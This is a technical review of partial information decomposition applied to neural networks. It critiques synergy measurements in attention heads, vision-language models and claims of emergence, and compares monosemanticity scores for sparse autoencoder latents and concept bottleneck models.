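### Synergy in networks that learn several tasks

Proca and colleagues took pairs of neurons in one layer as the sources and the whole next layer as the target, averaged the atoms over the pairs, and divided them by the mutual information. Their networks had one or two hidden layers of ten neurons, and they trained ten copies for each experiment. The work first appeared in 2022, and *PLOS Computational Biology* published it in 2024.

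The simplest networks received two input bits and learned either to copy the first or to compute XOR. Training with dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. Proca and colleagues then removed neurons from the trained networks one at a time. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more damage than removing the least synergistic first, especially in the XOR networks. The copying networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone.

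In a second experiment, agents in a simulated 3D world had to move forwards or backwards to find a reward, and the types of barrier around them served as input bits. Synergy increased when the task changed from the XOR of two barriers to the XOR of three, although the agents never fully mastered the harder version. It didn't increase when the reward was farther away but the rule stayed the same.

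In the third experiment, recurrent networks, which retain some memory of earlier inputs, learned pairs of tasks. Each task involved comparing two stimuli, and the relevant stimuli came through one of two input channels. Networks that learned both tasks at the same time had higher synergy when the tasks used different channels than when they used the same one. Networks that learned tasks with different channels one after the other partly forgot the first task and ended up with less synergy.

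Proca and colleagues interpret this as evidence that synergy helps a network integrate different kinds of input. However, they measured synergy with MMI, which counts half of the information from two neurons as synergy when the neurons record separate things. Tasks with different channels give neurons more independent things to record, so MMI synergy could rise even if the network never combined the channels. They repeated the analysis with I_min for the first two experiments and got consistent results, but I_min has the same fault. BROJA or I_dep would have been a better check.

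They also predict that neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of stimuli and tasks, will be synergistic, while neurons that respond to one thing will have mainly unique and redundant information. This would connect synergy with polysemantic features, but it can't be true in general when the target is the next layer. Suppose one neuron copies A, another copies B, and the next layer is a single neuron that computes their XOR. The first two neurons have 1 bit of synergy about the next layer, although each encodes one factor. If a further layer copies the XOR neuron, the XOR neuron's information about that layer is not synergistic, although the XOR neuron depends on two factors.

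Their supplementary results include the measurement closest to a test of what a network encodes. It takes the two input bits, A and B, as the sources and the first hidden layer, Z, as the target. In the copying networks, where B is irrelevant, dropout significantly reduced both the redundancy and the synergy from the input. If A is the more informative bit, MMI synergy is exactly I(Z;B|A), the test for a single factor, and dividing it by the total information gives 1 minus the best factor's share.

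So dropout brought the hidden layer closer to encoding A alone. If a whole layer passes this test, each of its neurons does too, because a neuron can't contain information that the layer doesn't. But Proca and colleagues sorted the activations into three bins, so they could have missed a small amount of information about B.

### Attention heads and their own future

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied language models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite families. They analyzed attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For DeepSeek, they instead analyzed experts, which are subnetworks, only some of which run for each token.

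Each model wrote 100-token responses to prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to inventing stories. At every token, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector. For each pair of heads, they then decomposed the information that the two current lengths give about the two next lengths:

I(head 1 now, head 2 now; head 1 next, head 2 next)

This extension of PID, called integrated information decomposition, sorts information by its type at the current token and at the next one. There are four types at each token, which gives 16 atoms. The researchers used two of these atoms: information that stays redundant from one token to the next, and information that stays synergistic. For each head, they averaged each atom over all the pairs that include that head. They then ranked the heads on both averages and subtracted one rank from the other.

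In every model studied, synergy was relatively high in the middle layers, and redundancy was relatively high in the early and late layers. In Pythia-1B, which has public snapshots from different stages of training, the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually. Luppi and colleagues had reported a similar contrast in the human brain in 2022, with more redundancy in sensory and motor regions and more synergy in regions associated with complex thought.

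Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then tested whether the synergistic heads matter. Disabling heads in order of synergy changed the models' next-token probabilities more than disabling them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads reduced accuracy least. They also fine-tuned half of the heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half (an effect size of about 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (about 5.0). With supervised fine-tuning, there was no significant difference.

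These interventions are good evidence that the ranking identifies important heads, but not that synergy makes them important, because the ranking also depends on depth. The random heads came from the whole network, so the difference may arise because middle layers are more sensitive to damage and more useful to train. Comparing synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations.

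Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use the lengths of two head outputs as the sources and the same two lengths one token later as the target, so their analysis involves no labelled factor. The length discards most of what a head could encode. If a head's output pointed in one direction for French and another for German but always had the same length, the analysis would measure no information from it. The researchers acknowledge that using the length is a simplification.

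It is unclear which redundancy measure the study used. Its methods section gives the formula for I_min, but Riedl and Rosas state in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the study used MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. If the study used MMI, two heads that each encode one factor and never interact can appear highly synergistic.

For example, suppose that one head's output is long in French text, another's is long inside quotation marks, and each is short otherwise. Suppose also that the two factors are independent fair bits, each of which keeps its value from one token to the next 90% of the time. Each head's length then gives 0.531 bits of information about its own next length and none about the other's. Under MMI, persistent redundancy is the smallest of the four mutual informations between one head's current length and either head's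 next length, which is 0. Persistent synergy is 1.062 bits, equal to all the information the pair has about its future.

MMI's treatment of the pair feature, Z = (A,B), explains this result. Each head gives 0.531 bits about the joint future, so MMI assigns 0.531 bits to redundancy and 0.531 bits to synergy, and it does the same with past and future exchanged. The exchanged calculation puts 0.531 bits into the atom for synergy that becomes redundancy. Together, the two heads give only 0.531 bits about either head's future, so the two atoms for synergy that becomes unique must each be −0.531. The four atoms that start as synergy must add up to 0.531 bits, which leaves 1.062 bits for persistent synergy. A measure that satisfies independent identity would instead give 0.531 bits of persistent unique information in each head and no persistent synergy.

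Heads with steady, unrelated activity could therefore rank as the most synergistic. A control that pairs one head's series with another head's series from a different prompt could show how much of the middle-layer pattern comes from this, because it would preserve each head's persistence but remove any interaction between them.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same two atoms to head lengths in Qwen3-8B as it solved school mathematics problems. They also found the most synergistic heads in the middle layers. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, removing the most synergistic heads reduced accuracy the most, and removing redundant heads reduced it the least. When they measured only the contributions of the multilayer perceptrons, the other main component of each layer, synergy rose more gradually towards the later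 middle layers. The layer pattern therefore depends partly on which components one measures.

A separate experiment used labelled factors, but not PID. Its inputs were four-word sequences that follow a rule such as ABBA, written in two vocabularies with no words in common. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same rule. A classifier was trained to identify the rule from a layer's output on one vocabulary, then tested on the other. It was most accurate in the middle layers, where a similar classifier was less accurate at identifying the words themselves. These results are more direct evidence about what the middle layers encode than the synergy scores are, but they concern whole layers. The same sequences could also be used to test single features with PID, taking the rule and the words as sources and one feature's activation as the target.

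### Image and text as sources

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, so the image and the text are two obvious sources. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) used the average embedding (internal vector) of each as a source. The target was the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question, correct or not. The study analysed 26 models with 0.5 billion to 90 billion parameters, using BROJA estimated with BATCH.

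To find out what a vision-language model would answer from the text alone, researchers in one study replaced the image embeddings with random noise of the same mean and spread. They did the reverse for the image alone. Redundancy and unique visual information were small throughout. Synergy was high on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and POPE, which asks whether particular objects are present. On Reefknot, which tests relations between objects, and PMC-VQA, which tests medical knowledge, synergy was lower and the text had more unique information.

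The table gives the rank correlations across models between accuracy and three quantities:

| Dataset | Synergy | Unique to text | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.750 | 0.194 | −0.757 |
| POPE | 0.742 | −0.009 | −0.701 |
| Reefknot | 0.357 | 0.313 | −0.348 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.432 | 0.406 | −0.587 |

Models with more synergy were clearly more accurate on MMBench and POPE. They also lost more accuracy when Xiu and colleagues removed the image, with correlations of 0.809 on MMBench and 0.744 on POPE. This supports the view that synergy reflects how much models actually use the image. The corresponding correlations were lower on Reefknot (0.459) and PMC-VQA (0.400).

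Most of this result can be obtained without PID. Co-information equals redundancy minus synergy, and because redundancy was small, co-information predicts accuracy about as well as synergy does on three datasets. On PMC-VQA it predicts accuracy better. The absolute sizes of the PID atoms are less reliable, since the BATCH estimator can badly underestimate synergy.

Xiu and colleagues also compared families of models. The InternVL and recent Qwen models relied more on synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on the text, and these tendencies were similar across tasks. Within a family, when a larger model was more accurate, it usually had more synergy too. An exception was Qwen2.5-VL, where accuracy rose by 1.3 points from the 3-billion- to the 7-billion-parameter version while the share of synergy fell by 6.3.

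One study converted the activations at each layer into a provisional answer to see where synergy arises. Synergy typically appeared in the middle-to-late layers, often weakened in the layers that followed, and then rose sharply at the last layer. As LLaVA-1.5 trained, synergy stayed low while it learned to align image and text embeddings, and increased once it began learning to follow instructions about images.

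A model's answer can have high synergy even if each of its features encodes one variable. To answer "What colour is the car?", a model might use one feature that records that the question is about colour and another that records that the car is red. The answer would depend on both the text and the picture, though neither feature mixes the two. PID could show whether a feature is visual, textual or joint if a researcher kept the same sources and used that feature as the target. But a purely visual feature might still respond to both cats and cars, so this result wouldn't show that it encodes one variable.

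In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a component of the network, the attention head, as the target. They compared each head's output on the intact input with its output when noise replaced the image, the text or both. A head's visual score is high if keeping only the image preserves much of its normal output, and its language score works the same way for the text. They calculated these scores from the angles between output vectors, not from probabilities, and call the method an analogue of PID. They subtract both scores from the total to get a synergy score. They show that this score would approximate synergy minus redundancy if the angles behaved like mutual informations, so it has the same limits as co-information.

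The paper's "synergy heads" are the heads left after removing those with little influence and those that are mainly visual or mainly linguistic. They are not selected for high synergy scores. A head that recorded something from the image and something unrelated from the text, without combining them, could qualify, so in that respect the category is closer to polysemantic than to synergistic.

Qin and colleagues measured the ratio of visual to language information in these heads over about 9,000 tokens from 50 captions. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.54 for correct tokens and from 0.28 to 0.62 for hallucinated ones. They then rescaled the image and text contributions within the heads to a chosen balance. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mention an object missing from the picture fell from 51.0% to 36.9%, and accuracy on POPE rose from 84.0% to 88.5%. For Qwen2-VL, which hallucinated less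 to begin with, the share fell only from 25.0% to 23.1%.

The balance between the two modalities therefore affects hallucination, but the experiments don't show that synergy affects it. An earlier method, EAH, strengthened visual attention without this decomposition and reduced the share for LLaVA-1.5 to 36.4%, although its captions mentioned fewer of the objects that were present.

### Synergy as a criterion for emergence

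In an October 2026 paper, Riedl and Rosas propose using PID more widely, to judge whether a system's behaviour is emergent. They argue that researchers often call a system's abilities emergent without saying what would count as evidence. Under their proposal, behaviour is emergent only if the parts of the system have synergistic information about a relevant outcome. They apply this to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI.

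Requiring a stated target and stated parts would be an improvement because it would make such claims easier to dispute. But positive synergy is a weak criterion, since even the leaky sum meets it, although its two factors only add. Riedl and Rosas word the criterion as a necessary condition, but in their example of people working with AI they treat any positive synergy as sufficient.

One of their tests avoids calculating atoms. It takes some summary V of the whole system, such as a group's total error, and compares how well V predicts its own future with how well the parts predict it:

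Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part now; V later)

Persistence and addition alone can produce a positive Ψ, which is supposed to indicate that the whole contains predictive information beyond that of its parts. In one example, two agents never interact, and their contributions are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Each contribution has a correlation of 0.9 with the same agent's next one, and V is the sum of the two contributions. V then has 1.198 bits of information about its own future, and each agent's contribution has 0.375 bits about V's future, so Ψ is 0.449 bits.

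Riedl's experiment with groups of ten language-model agents had a structure similar to this example. The agents proposed integers that had to add up to a hidden number, and V was the group's error. Both Ψ and the pairwise synergy were significantly positive after a correction for bias. Riedl also addressed the main worry by checking the results against a null model that accounts for persistence, and the conclusion depends more on that check than on the sign of Ψ.

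Riedl and Rosas say that no redundancy measure is best for every purpose, and that MMI suits Gaussian variables but may be inappropriate elsewhere, where it can still serve as an upper bound on redundancy. An upper bound on redundancy is not conservative in a test of emergence, however. Synergy equals redundancy minus co-information, so the measure that gives the most redundancy also gives the most synergy. The lower limit on synergy from the three PID equations is the safe figure for establishing that synergy exists.

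Their argument about human–AI teams is sounder in this respect. They focus on problems that the AI can't solve alone, where its answers carry almost no information about the outcome. Redundancy must then be close to zero under any non-negative measure, so the estimate of synergy barely depends on which measure they use.

They also make predictions about training, including one about grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later starts to generalise. They expect redundancy to dominate during memorisation and synergy to rise abruptly when generalisation begins. The small classifiers give some reason for doubt, since representational complexity peaked while the network was memorising random labels and fell as it learned real digits. That evidence comes from different tasks and from I_sx, so it doesn't refute the prediction, but a test would need to fix the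 target and the measure in advance.

For all such claims, Riedl and Rosas recommend justifying the choice of parts, target, timescale and measure, and repeating the analysis with alternatives. The agent experiment used three targets and two measures, MMI and I_min, but adding the second measure did little to test whether the results depended on the choice of measure.

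## Testing sparse autoencoder features, and the other scores available

No published study seems to apply PID to single SAE latents with labelled concepts as the sources. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses BROJA's definition of unique information, but to study how language models reason. Researchers mostly use other scores to test whether a latent is monosemantic, and a worked example makes it easier to compare these with PID.

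### A latent for French legal text

Suppose a latent is active on French legal texts and nothing else. Let A be whether a text is French and B whether it is legal. If A and B are independent and each is true of 10% of texts, the latent is active on 1% of texts.

The researcher fixes the list of concepts before looking at the latent, because adding "French legal text" afterwards would turn the latent into a copy of one factor. The labels here describe whole texts, but an SAE gives an activation for every token, so the researcher also needs a rule for combining the activations. In this example, Z is 1 if the latent fires anywhere in the text.

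Next comes the conditional test. A and B together determine Z, so they carry all of its entropy, which is 0.081 bits. If a text isn't French, Z must be 0. If it is French, Z is 1 with probability 10%, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. On average, then, knowing the language leaves 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.047 bits:

I(Z;A) = 0.081 − 0.047 = 0.034

I(Z;B|A) = 0.047

The figures are the same with A and B exchanged. Neither conditional value is zero, so the latent doesn't encode a single concept from this list. The values are small only because the latent is rarely active, and a test with a fixed threshold of 0.05 bits would have passed it as encoding one concept. The second concept adds 58% of the total information.

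The 58% is unique information plus synergy, so it doesn't follow that 58% of the latent's information needs both concepts. With the latent as the target, Tokui and Sato's bounds put the synergy between 0.013 and 0.047 bits, or 16% to 58% of the total. Redundancy and each concept's unique information can each be anything from 0 to 0.034 bits.

The choice of measure matters a lot within that range. A and B relate to the latent in the same way, so BROJA assigns no unique information to either, and synergy reaches its maximum of 58% of the total information. I_dep assigns each concept 0.029 bits of unique information, leaving 0.005 bits of redundancy and 0.018 bits (22%) of synergy. I would report both synergy figures, because the concepts are independent and the 58% depends on unique information being zero.

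A "French or legal" latent, which fires on any text that is French, legal or both, would have nearly the same synergy under BROJA, so the researcher also needs the firing rate in each of the four groups of texts.

For the controls, suppose there are 5,000 texts, of which about 50 are French and legal. Shuffling the legal labels among the French texts, and separately among the others, gives an estimate of about 0.00014 bits, so the 0.047 bits are not due to sampling error. Wrong language labels can't explain them either, because the two concepts are independent. The concepts probably wouldn't be independent in a real corpus, so it would be safer to collect equal numbers of French legal, French non-legal, non-French legal and non-French non-legal texts. The second concept would then add 0.5 bits.

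Real latents are also less regular than this one. If it also fired on 5% of the other French texts, language would have at least 0.028 bits of unique information, out of a total of 0.084 bits, under any non-negative measure.

The tidy latent therefore depends on both concepts and responds to their conjunction, and it has some synergy under any non-negative measure. Whether either concept has unique information depends on the measure. A researcher can still reasonably treat French legal text as a single concept.

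### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts labelled concepts, then uses only those predictions to produce its final answer. Here the labels already exist, and the worry is much the same. A predicted probability of 0.8 instead of 0.7 for "has wings" may carry information that the final stage can use about the bird other than whether it has wings, which researchers call leakage. PID doesn't seem to have been used to measure leakage, but other information measures have.

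Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c)

where y is the correct answer, c the true concepts and ĉ the predicted ones. In PID terms, this is the unique information of ĉ plus the synergy of ĉ and c, with y as the target. They estimate it by training one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict it from c and ĉ, then comparing their losses.

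The estimate was tested on synthetic data with 30 levels of leakage, meaning extra information entering ĉ, with 50 or 200 concepts and up to 10,000 samples. The estimates mostly fell as the true leakage fell, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, tracked it most reliably. Some settings gave negative estimates, which are impossible for the true quantity, so the trend in the estimates is more trustworthy than their values.

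Two other scores compare predicted concepts with true ones directly. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept has about the answer, compared with its true value. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts have about each other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for four designs, each trained once:

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
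|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| CBM (the standard design) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

CEM replaces each concept's single number with a vector, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that such richer representations tend to leak more. ECBM predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so nothing pushes its concepts to leak, which makes its near-zero scores less impressive. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such a route around the concepts as itself a form of leakage.

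Comparing one or two concepts at a time can also miss synergy. Suppose the answer is the XOR of concept 1 and some unlisted bit, and the network stores this bit in its prediction for an unrelated concept 2. Neither prediction alone gives any information about the answer, and the two predictions are independent of each other, so both scores in the table are zero, while the conditional measure is 1 bit.

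The conditional measure, however, counts only leakage that helps to predict the answer. Testing whether the prediction for concept 1 also encodes concept 2 requires making that prediction the target and measuring I(ĉ₁; c₂ | c₁). This is the test applied to the French legal latent.

### Scores based on similar examples

Most SAE latents have no labels, which is why several scores do without them. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, start from the idea that the images which activate a monosemantic latent should resemble each other. Their MonoSemanticity score is a weighted average over pairs of images:

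MS = Σ w(n,m) s(n,m) / Σ w(n,m)

Here s(n,m) is the cosine similarity of the two images according to a separate image model, and w(n,m) is the product of the latent's activations on them, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs, but the reported scores near 1 for rarely active latents make sense only if it divides by the total weight.)

The score agrees fairly well with human judgments. Pach and colleagues showed users the top images for two neurons or latents and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% when the two scores were close to 94% when they were far apart. In CLIP, a model that links images to text, the best original neuron in each layer tested scored 0.01. The best latent scored at least 0.57, even in SAEs with no more latents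 than the layer had neurons.

A text version of this score would give the French legal latent a high score, since French legal texts resemble each other. It would probably give the "French or legal" latent a lower score, because a French recipe has little in common with an English contract. This is an advantage over PID synergy, which is nearly the same for both latents. But a latent for one broad concept, such as the colour red, may also get a low score because red things differ in other ways.

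The image model matters too. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that two arbitrary images have an average similarity of 0.52 according to CLIP but only 0.07 according to another model, DINOv3. CLIP therefore inflates the MonoSemanticity score. Their alternative, the Tversky score, describes each image by the set B of SAE latents active on it. A latent's score is the average overlap between the sets of two images that activate it:

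|B₁ ∩ B₂| / |B₁ ∪ B₂|

Tversky's general formula can weight the differences between the sets unequally, but here the weights are equal. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the correlation with the MonoSemanticity score across latents was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases. For CLIP, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

They also deleted the latents most relevant to an image class and measured how much accuracy a simple classifier lost on that class. Deleting one latent reduced accuracy more for SAEs with higher average Tversky scores, with correlations of 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for a third model, BLIP2. The MonoSemanticity score correlated more strongly with the loss for DINOv3 and BLIP2, and less strongly for CLIP.

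I have two reservations about the Tversky score. The first is that sparser SAEs have a higher baseline. Any two images that activate a latent share at least that latent. If each image has K active latents and the two share no others, the overlap is 1/(2K − 1), which is 0.053 for K = 10 and 0.008 for K = 64. This may partly explain why one type of SAE scored much higher at K = 10. The second is that co-occurring features can raise the score. Filus and Pokuciński give the example of a latent for bird wings, which scores well because beaks and feathers usually appear in the same pictures. A latent that merged wings and beaks would score well for the same reason.

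### Separability, explanations and effective features

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, do use labels, such as the topic of a news article. Their concept separability score measures how different a latent's activations are across k classes:

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the activations pooled over the classes with equal weight, minus their average entropy within a class. When the classes are equally common, it equals the mutual information between the activation and the class label. Separability therefore increases with total information, which was a problem in Bricken and colleagues' example with four text patterns. The neuron that fires for two unrelated patterns has 1 bit and scores 0.71. The neuron that fires for one has 0.81 bits and would score 0.64.

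Fereidouni and colleagues avoid that result with a special rule that gives a score of 1 to any neuron whose activations all belong to one class. But if the cleaner neuron also fires on just 1% of the cases of a second pattern, the rule no longer applies and the neuron's score drops to 0.63, below the polysemantic neuron's.

On the language model Gemma-2-2B, average separability on DBpedia, which has 14 classes, was 0.405 for the original neurons and 0.680 for a large SAE. On a dataset of emotions, it rose from 0.322 to 0.446. I think this is good evidence that the SAE latents are more informative about the labels than the neurons are, and weaker evidence that each latent encodes one variable.

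Zhang and Wang take a broader approach. They want an SAE's latents to form a set of atomic units for explaining a network, and derive five requirements: the latents shouldn't duplicate each other, they should cover all the concepts, each should stand for one concept, all should be in use, and only a few should be active on any one input. Only the third concerns monosemanticity, and they test it with a method called DAME. One language model writes an explanation of the latent from examples. A second sees only the explanation and three new examples, and ranks the examples by how strongly it expects them to activate the latent. The score is the proportion of rankings that are exactly right, and random guessing would score 17%.

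DAME also groups the latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation. The most dominant quarter averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs, and the dominant latents matter most to any explanation. In dictionaries of thousands of latents, the median share of the ten most frequently active was 7.8% of the activation on an input.

An accurate explanation can still describe a mixture. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained SAEs with a penalty on latents whose directions are easy to rebuild from a small set of shared directions. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the penalised SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". In a related test of explanations, with scores from −1 to 1, the single latent scored 0.727 and its replacements 0.681 and 0.174. The mixed latent presumably scored highest because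 "the word too" describes it perfectly. The penalty raised the average score over all latents from 0.230 to 0.248.

The last of these scores describes a whole layer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, take each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation and compute

F = exp(Σ pᵢ ln(1/pᵢ))

which they call the number of effective features. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In 100 toy models, the result had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated from the models' weights. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents were active at some point but counted as only 5,600 effective features. F can't test a single latent, however. Ten equally active latents give F = 10 whether each encodes one concept or five.

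| Method | Labels | Correlated concepts | Joint encoding | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional test and PID | One for every concept | Handled, if all combinations occur | Partly, with the firing rates | Labelling |
| MonoSemanticity score | None | Merged concepts look coherent | No | A separate image model |
| Concept separability | One set of exclusive classes | Not considered | No | Labelling |
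| Tversky score | None | Merged concepts look coherent | No | Low |
| DAME | None | Depends on the examples | Only if the explanation mentions it | Calls to language models |
| Effective features | None | Not considered | No | Low |

PID has an advantage only when the researcher already knows which concepts to suspect. With millions of latents and no labels, a score that takes little compute could pick out candidates, and PID could then test the most important ones.

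### Why SAEs merge concepts

Co-occurrence is more than a nuisance for these scores, because it also affects what an SAE learns. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study a setting where every concept has a known direction in activation space. They define the polysemanticity of an SAE with m latents as

P = (1/m) Σ (1 − highest cos² between the latent's direction and any concept's direction)

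P is 0 if every latent points along one concept, and ½ if every latent is an equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts. A direction with the leaky sum's weights, 1 and 0.3, has a P of only 0.08, although the second factor supplies 26% of the information about the leaky sum. P depends only on angles, whereas the information also depends on the noise.

They then ask when merging pays, given two other quantities: the rate, which is the average number of active latents, and the distortion, which is the average squared error of the rebuilt activation. Take three concepts, French, legal and medical, and an SAE with only two latents, both of which may be active at once. If the latents stand for legal and medical, every French text costs one unit of error. If one latent instead stands for French and legal together and fires when both are present, the SAE makes an error on each text that has just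 one of the two. Working through the cases gives their condition for the merged latent to win:

P(French and legal) > P(legal and not French)

An SAE in this toy setting does better to merge the concepts if more than half of the legal texts are French. In the earlier example only 10% were, so it would do better to keep the concepts separate.

Merging can reduce error even when concepts are uncorrelated. If all three concepts are independent and each is present in 60% of texts, separate latents give an error of 0.6 and merging reduces it to 0.48. Conversely, two rare concepts that appear together 40% of the time are strongly correlated but not worth merging. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is largely a property of the data. Their exact results assume that concepts are binary and at right angles. Real activations don't satisfy these assumptions, but the mechanism seems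 likely to carry over.

### A test for the scores themselves

The same paper proposes a way to check a polysemanticity score when nobody knows the true concepts. If an SAE has to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active latents, the lowest polysemanticity it can achieve stays the same or rises. Mencattini and colleagues argue that any valid score must show this pattern, and they test for it with two measures. The first, V, is calculated from pairs of SAEs in which one is tighter, meaning that neither its rate nor its distortion is higher than the other's and at least one of the two is lower. V is the proportion of these pairs in which the score rates the tighter SAE as less polysemantic. It would be 0 for a perfect score and 0.5 for a random one. The second measure, ρ, is a rank correlation over the whole collection of SAEs and should be near 1.

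They applied both to nine existing scores for SAEs trained on Gemma. (The paper also lists GPT-2 among its contributions but gives results only for Gemma.) The SAEs were of two types. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents active, and ReLU SAEs use a sparsity penalty. These are four of the nine scores:

| Score | What it checks | TopK: V | TopK: ρ | ReLU: V | ReLU: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
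| AutoInterp | Whether a language model's explanation predicts activity | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Absorption | Whether specific latents take over from general ones | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| Splitting | Whether one concept is spread over several latents | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can predict a known concept | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

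None of the nine scores did well. AutoInterp, the most expensive, did worst, and every score had a negative ρ on the ReLU SAEs.

I think these results are weak evidence against the scores. The theorem is about the best possible SAE within each budget, but the tests compare particular trained SAEs. A badly trained SAE may have both high distortion and mixed latents, so comparing it with a better one would show a violation even for the true P. The theorem is also weaker than it appears. It relies only on the fact that a looser budget allows more SAEs, and the minimum of any quantity, even a meaningless one, can't rise when there are more options.

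A PID score would therefore satisfy the theorem automatically. One candidate is the fraction of information that the best single concept does not supply, averaged over latents. Nobody seems to have tested such a score with V and ρ, and passing them would prove little.

The PID score rises when an SAE merges two concepts, as long as the concepts also appear separately. The second concept adds none of the information in a latent that copies one concept, and 58% of the information in the French legal latent. If 90% of French texts are legal and 90% of legal texts are French, with each still making up 10% of the total, the second concept still adds 0.047 bits, but this is only 11% of the latent's information. A latent that mixes the two directions equally still contributes ½ to P. The PID score is therefore least sensitive on data where merging benefits an SAE most. Evaluating on texts with the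 four combinations in equal numbers fixes this, because the fraction is then 62% whatever the training data looked like. Mencattini and colleagues suggest that better measures may need data with controlled meanings.

### Information carried and information used

The tests so far concern when a latent is active. PID uses only the joint probabilities of activations and labels, so its results would be the same even if the latent had no effect on the rest of the network. To find out what a latent does, a researcher has to change its activation and measure the effect on the output.

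In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letters of words in Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S", but it didn't fire on "short". Another latent, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead. Setting this second latent to zero reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the second latent's output and repeated the experiment, the effect disappeared.

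The information test can be applied here with two concepts, "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'". The second latent is a copy of the second concept, so the first concept adds no information about it once the second is known. The latent therefore passes as a feature that encodes one variable, even though it contributes a mixture of two to the network. The "starts with S" latent fails the test because whether it fires also depends on whether the word is "short", but the test can detect this only if "is the word 'short'" is among the concepts tested.

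Zhang and Wang describe the reverse, which they call feature sharding. Several latents write nearly the same direction into the network but fire in different contexts, such as colour in one kind of sentence and colour in another. PID would show that each latent depends on both colour and context, although its effect concerns only colour. Zhang and Wang found two such latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". They fired on 316 and 57 tokens respectively, with only 7 in common. When the researchers added each latent's direction to the network at places where neither was active, the two effects on the output were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

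A latent's firing pattern and its effect therefore need separate tests. For the French legal latent, a researcher could add its direction to English contracts and to French recipes. If the contracts become more French but the recipes don't become more legal, the latent promotes only "French", whatever inputs activate it. Setting the latent to zero on French legal texts would test whether the network relies on it, but the output might stay the same only because another latent supplies the same information.

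On average, what activates a latent seems related to its effect on the model's output. Pach and colleagues attached an SAE to the vision-language model LLaVA and strongly activated 1,000 latents, one at a time, while the model described a blank picture in one word. Activating a latent this way raised the average similarity between the model's answer and the images that normally activate that latent from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, the average similarity is 0.283 for correct pairs of images and words and 0.185 for random pairs.

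Results for deleting concepts have been more mixed. Fereidouni and colleagues tested whether SAE latents or Gemma's original neurons let them remove one concept more precisely while keeping the others. Setting the relevant latents to zero worked better than setting neurons to zero in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Their own method, which weakens an activation more when its value is typical of the unwanted concept, worked better with latents in 38 of 40. If each latent represented only one concept, setting latents to zero should have been enough.

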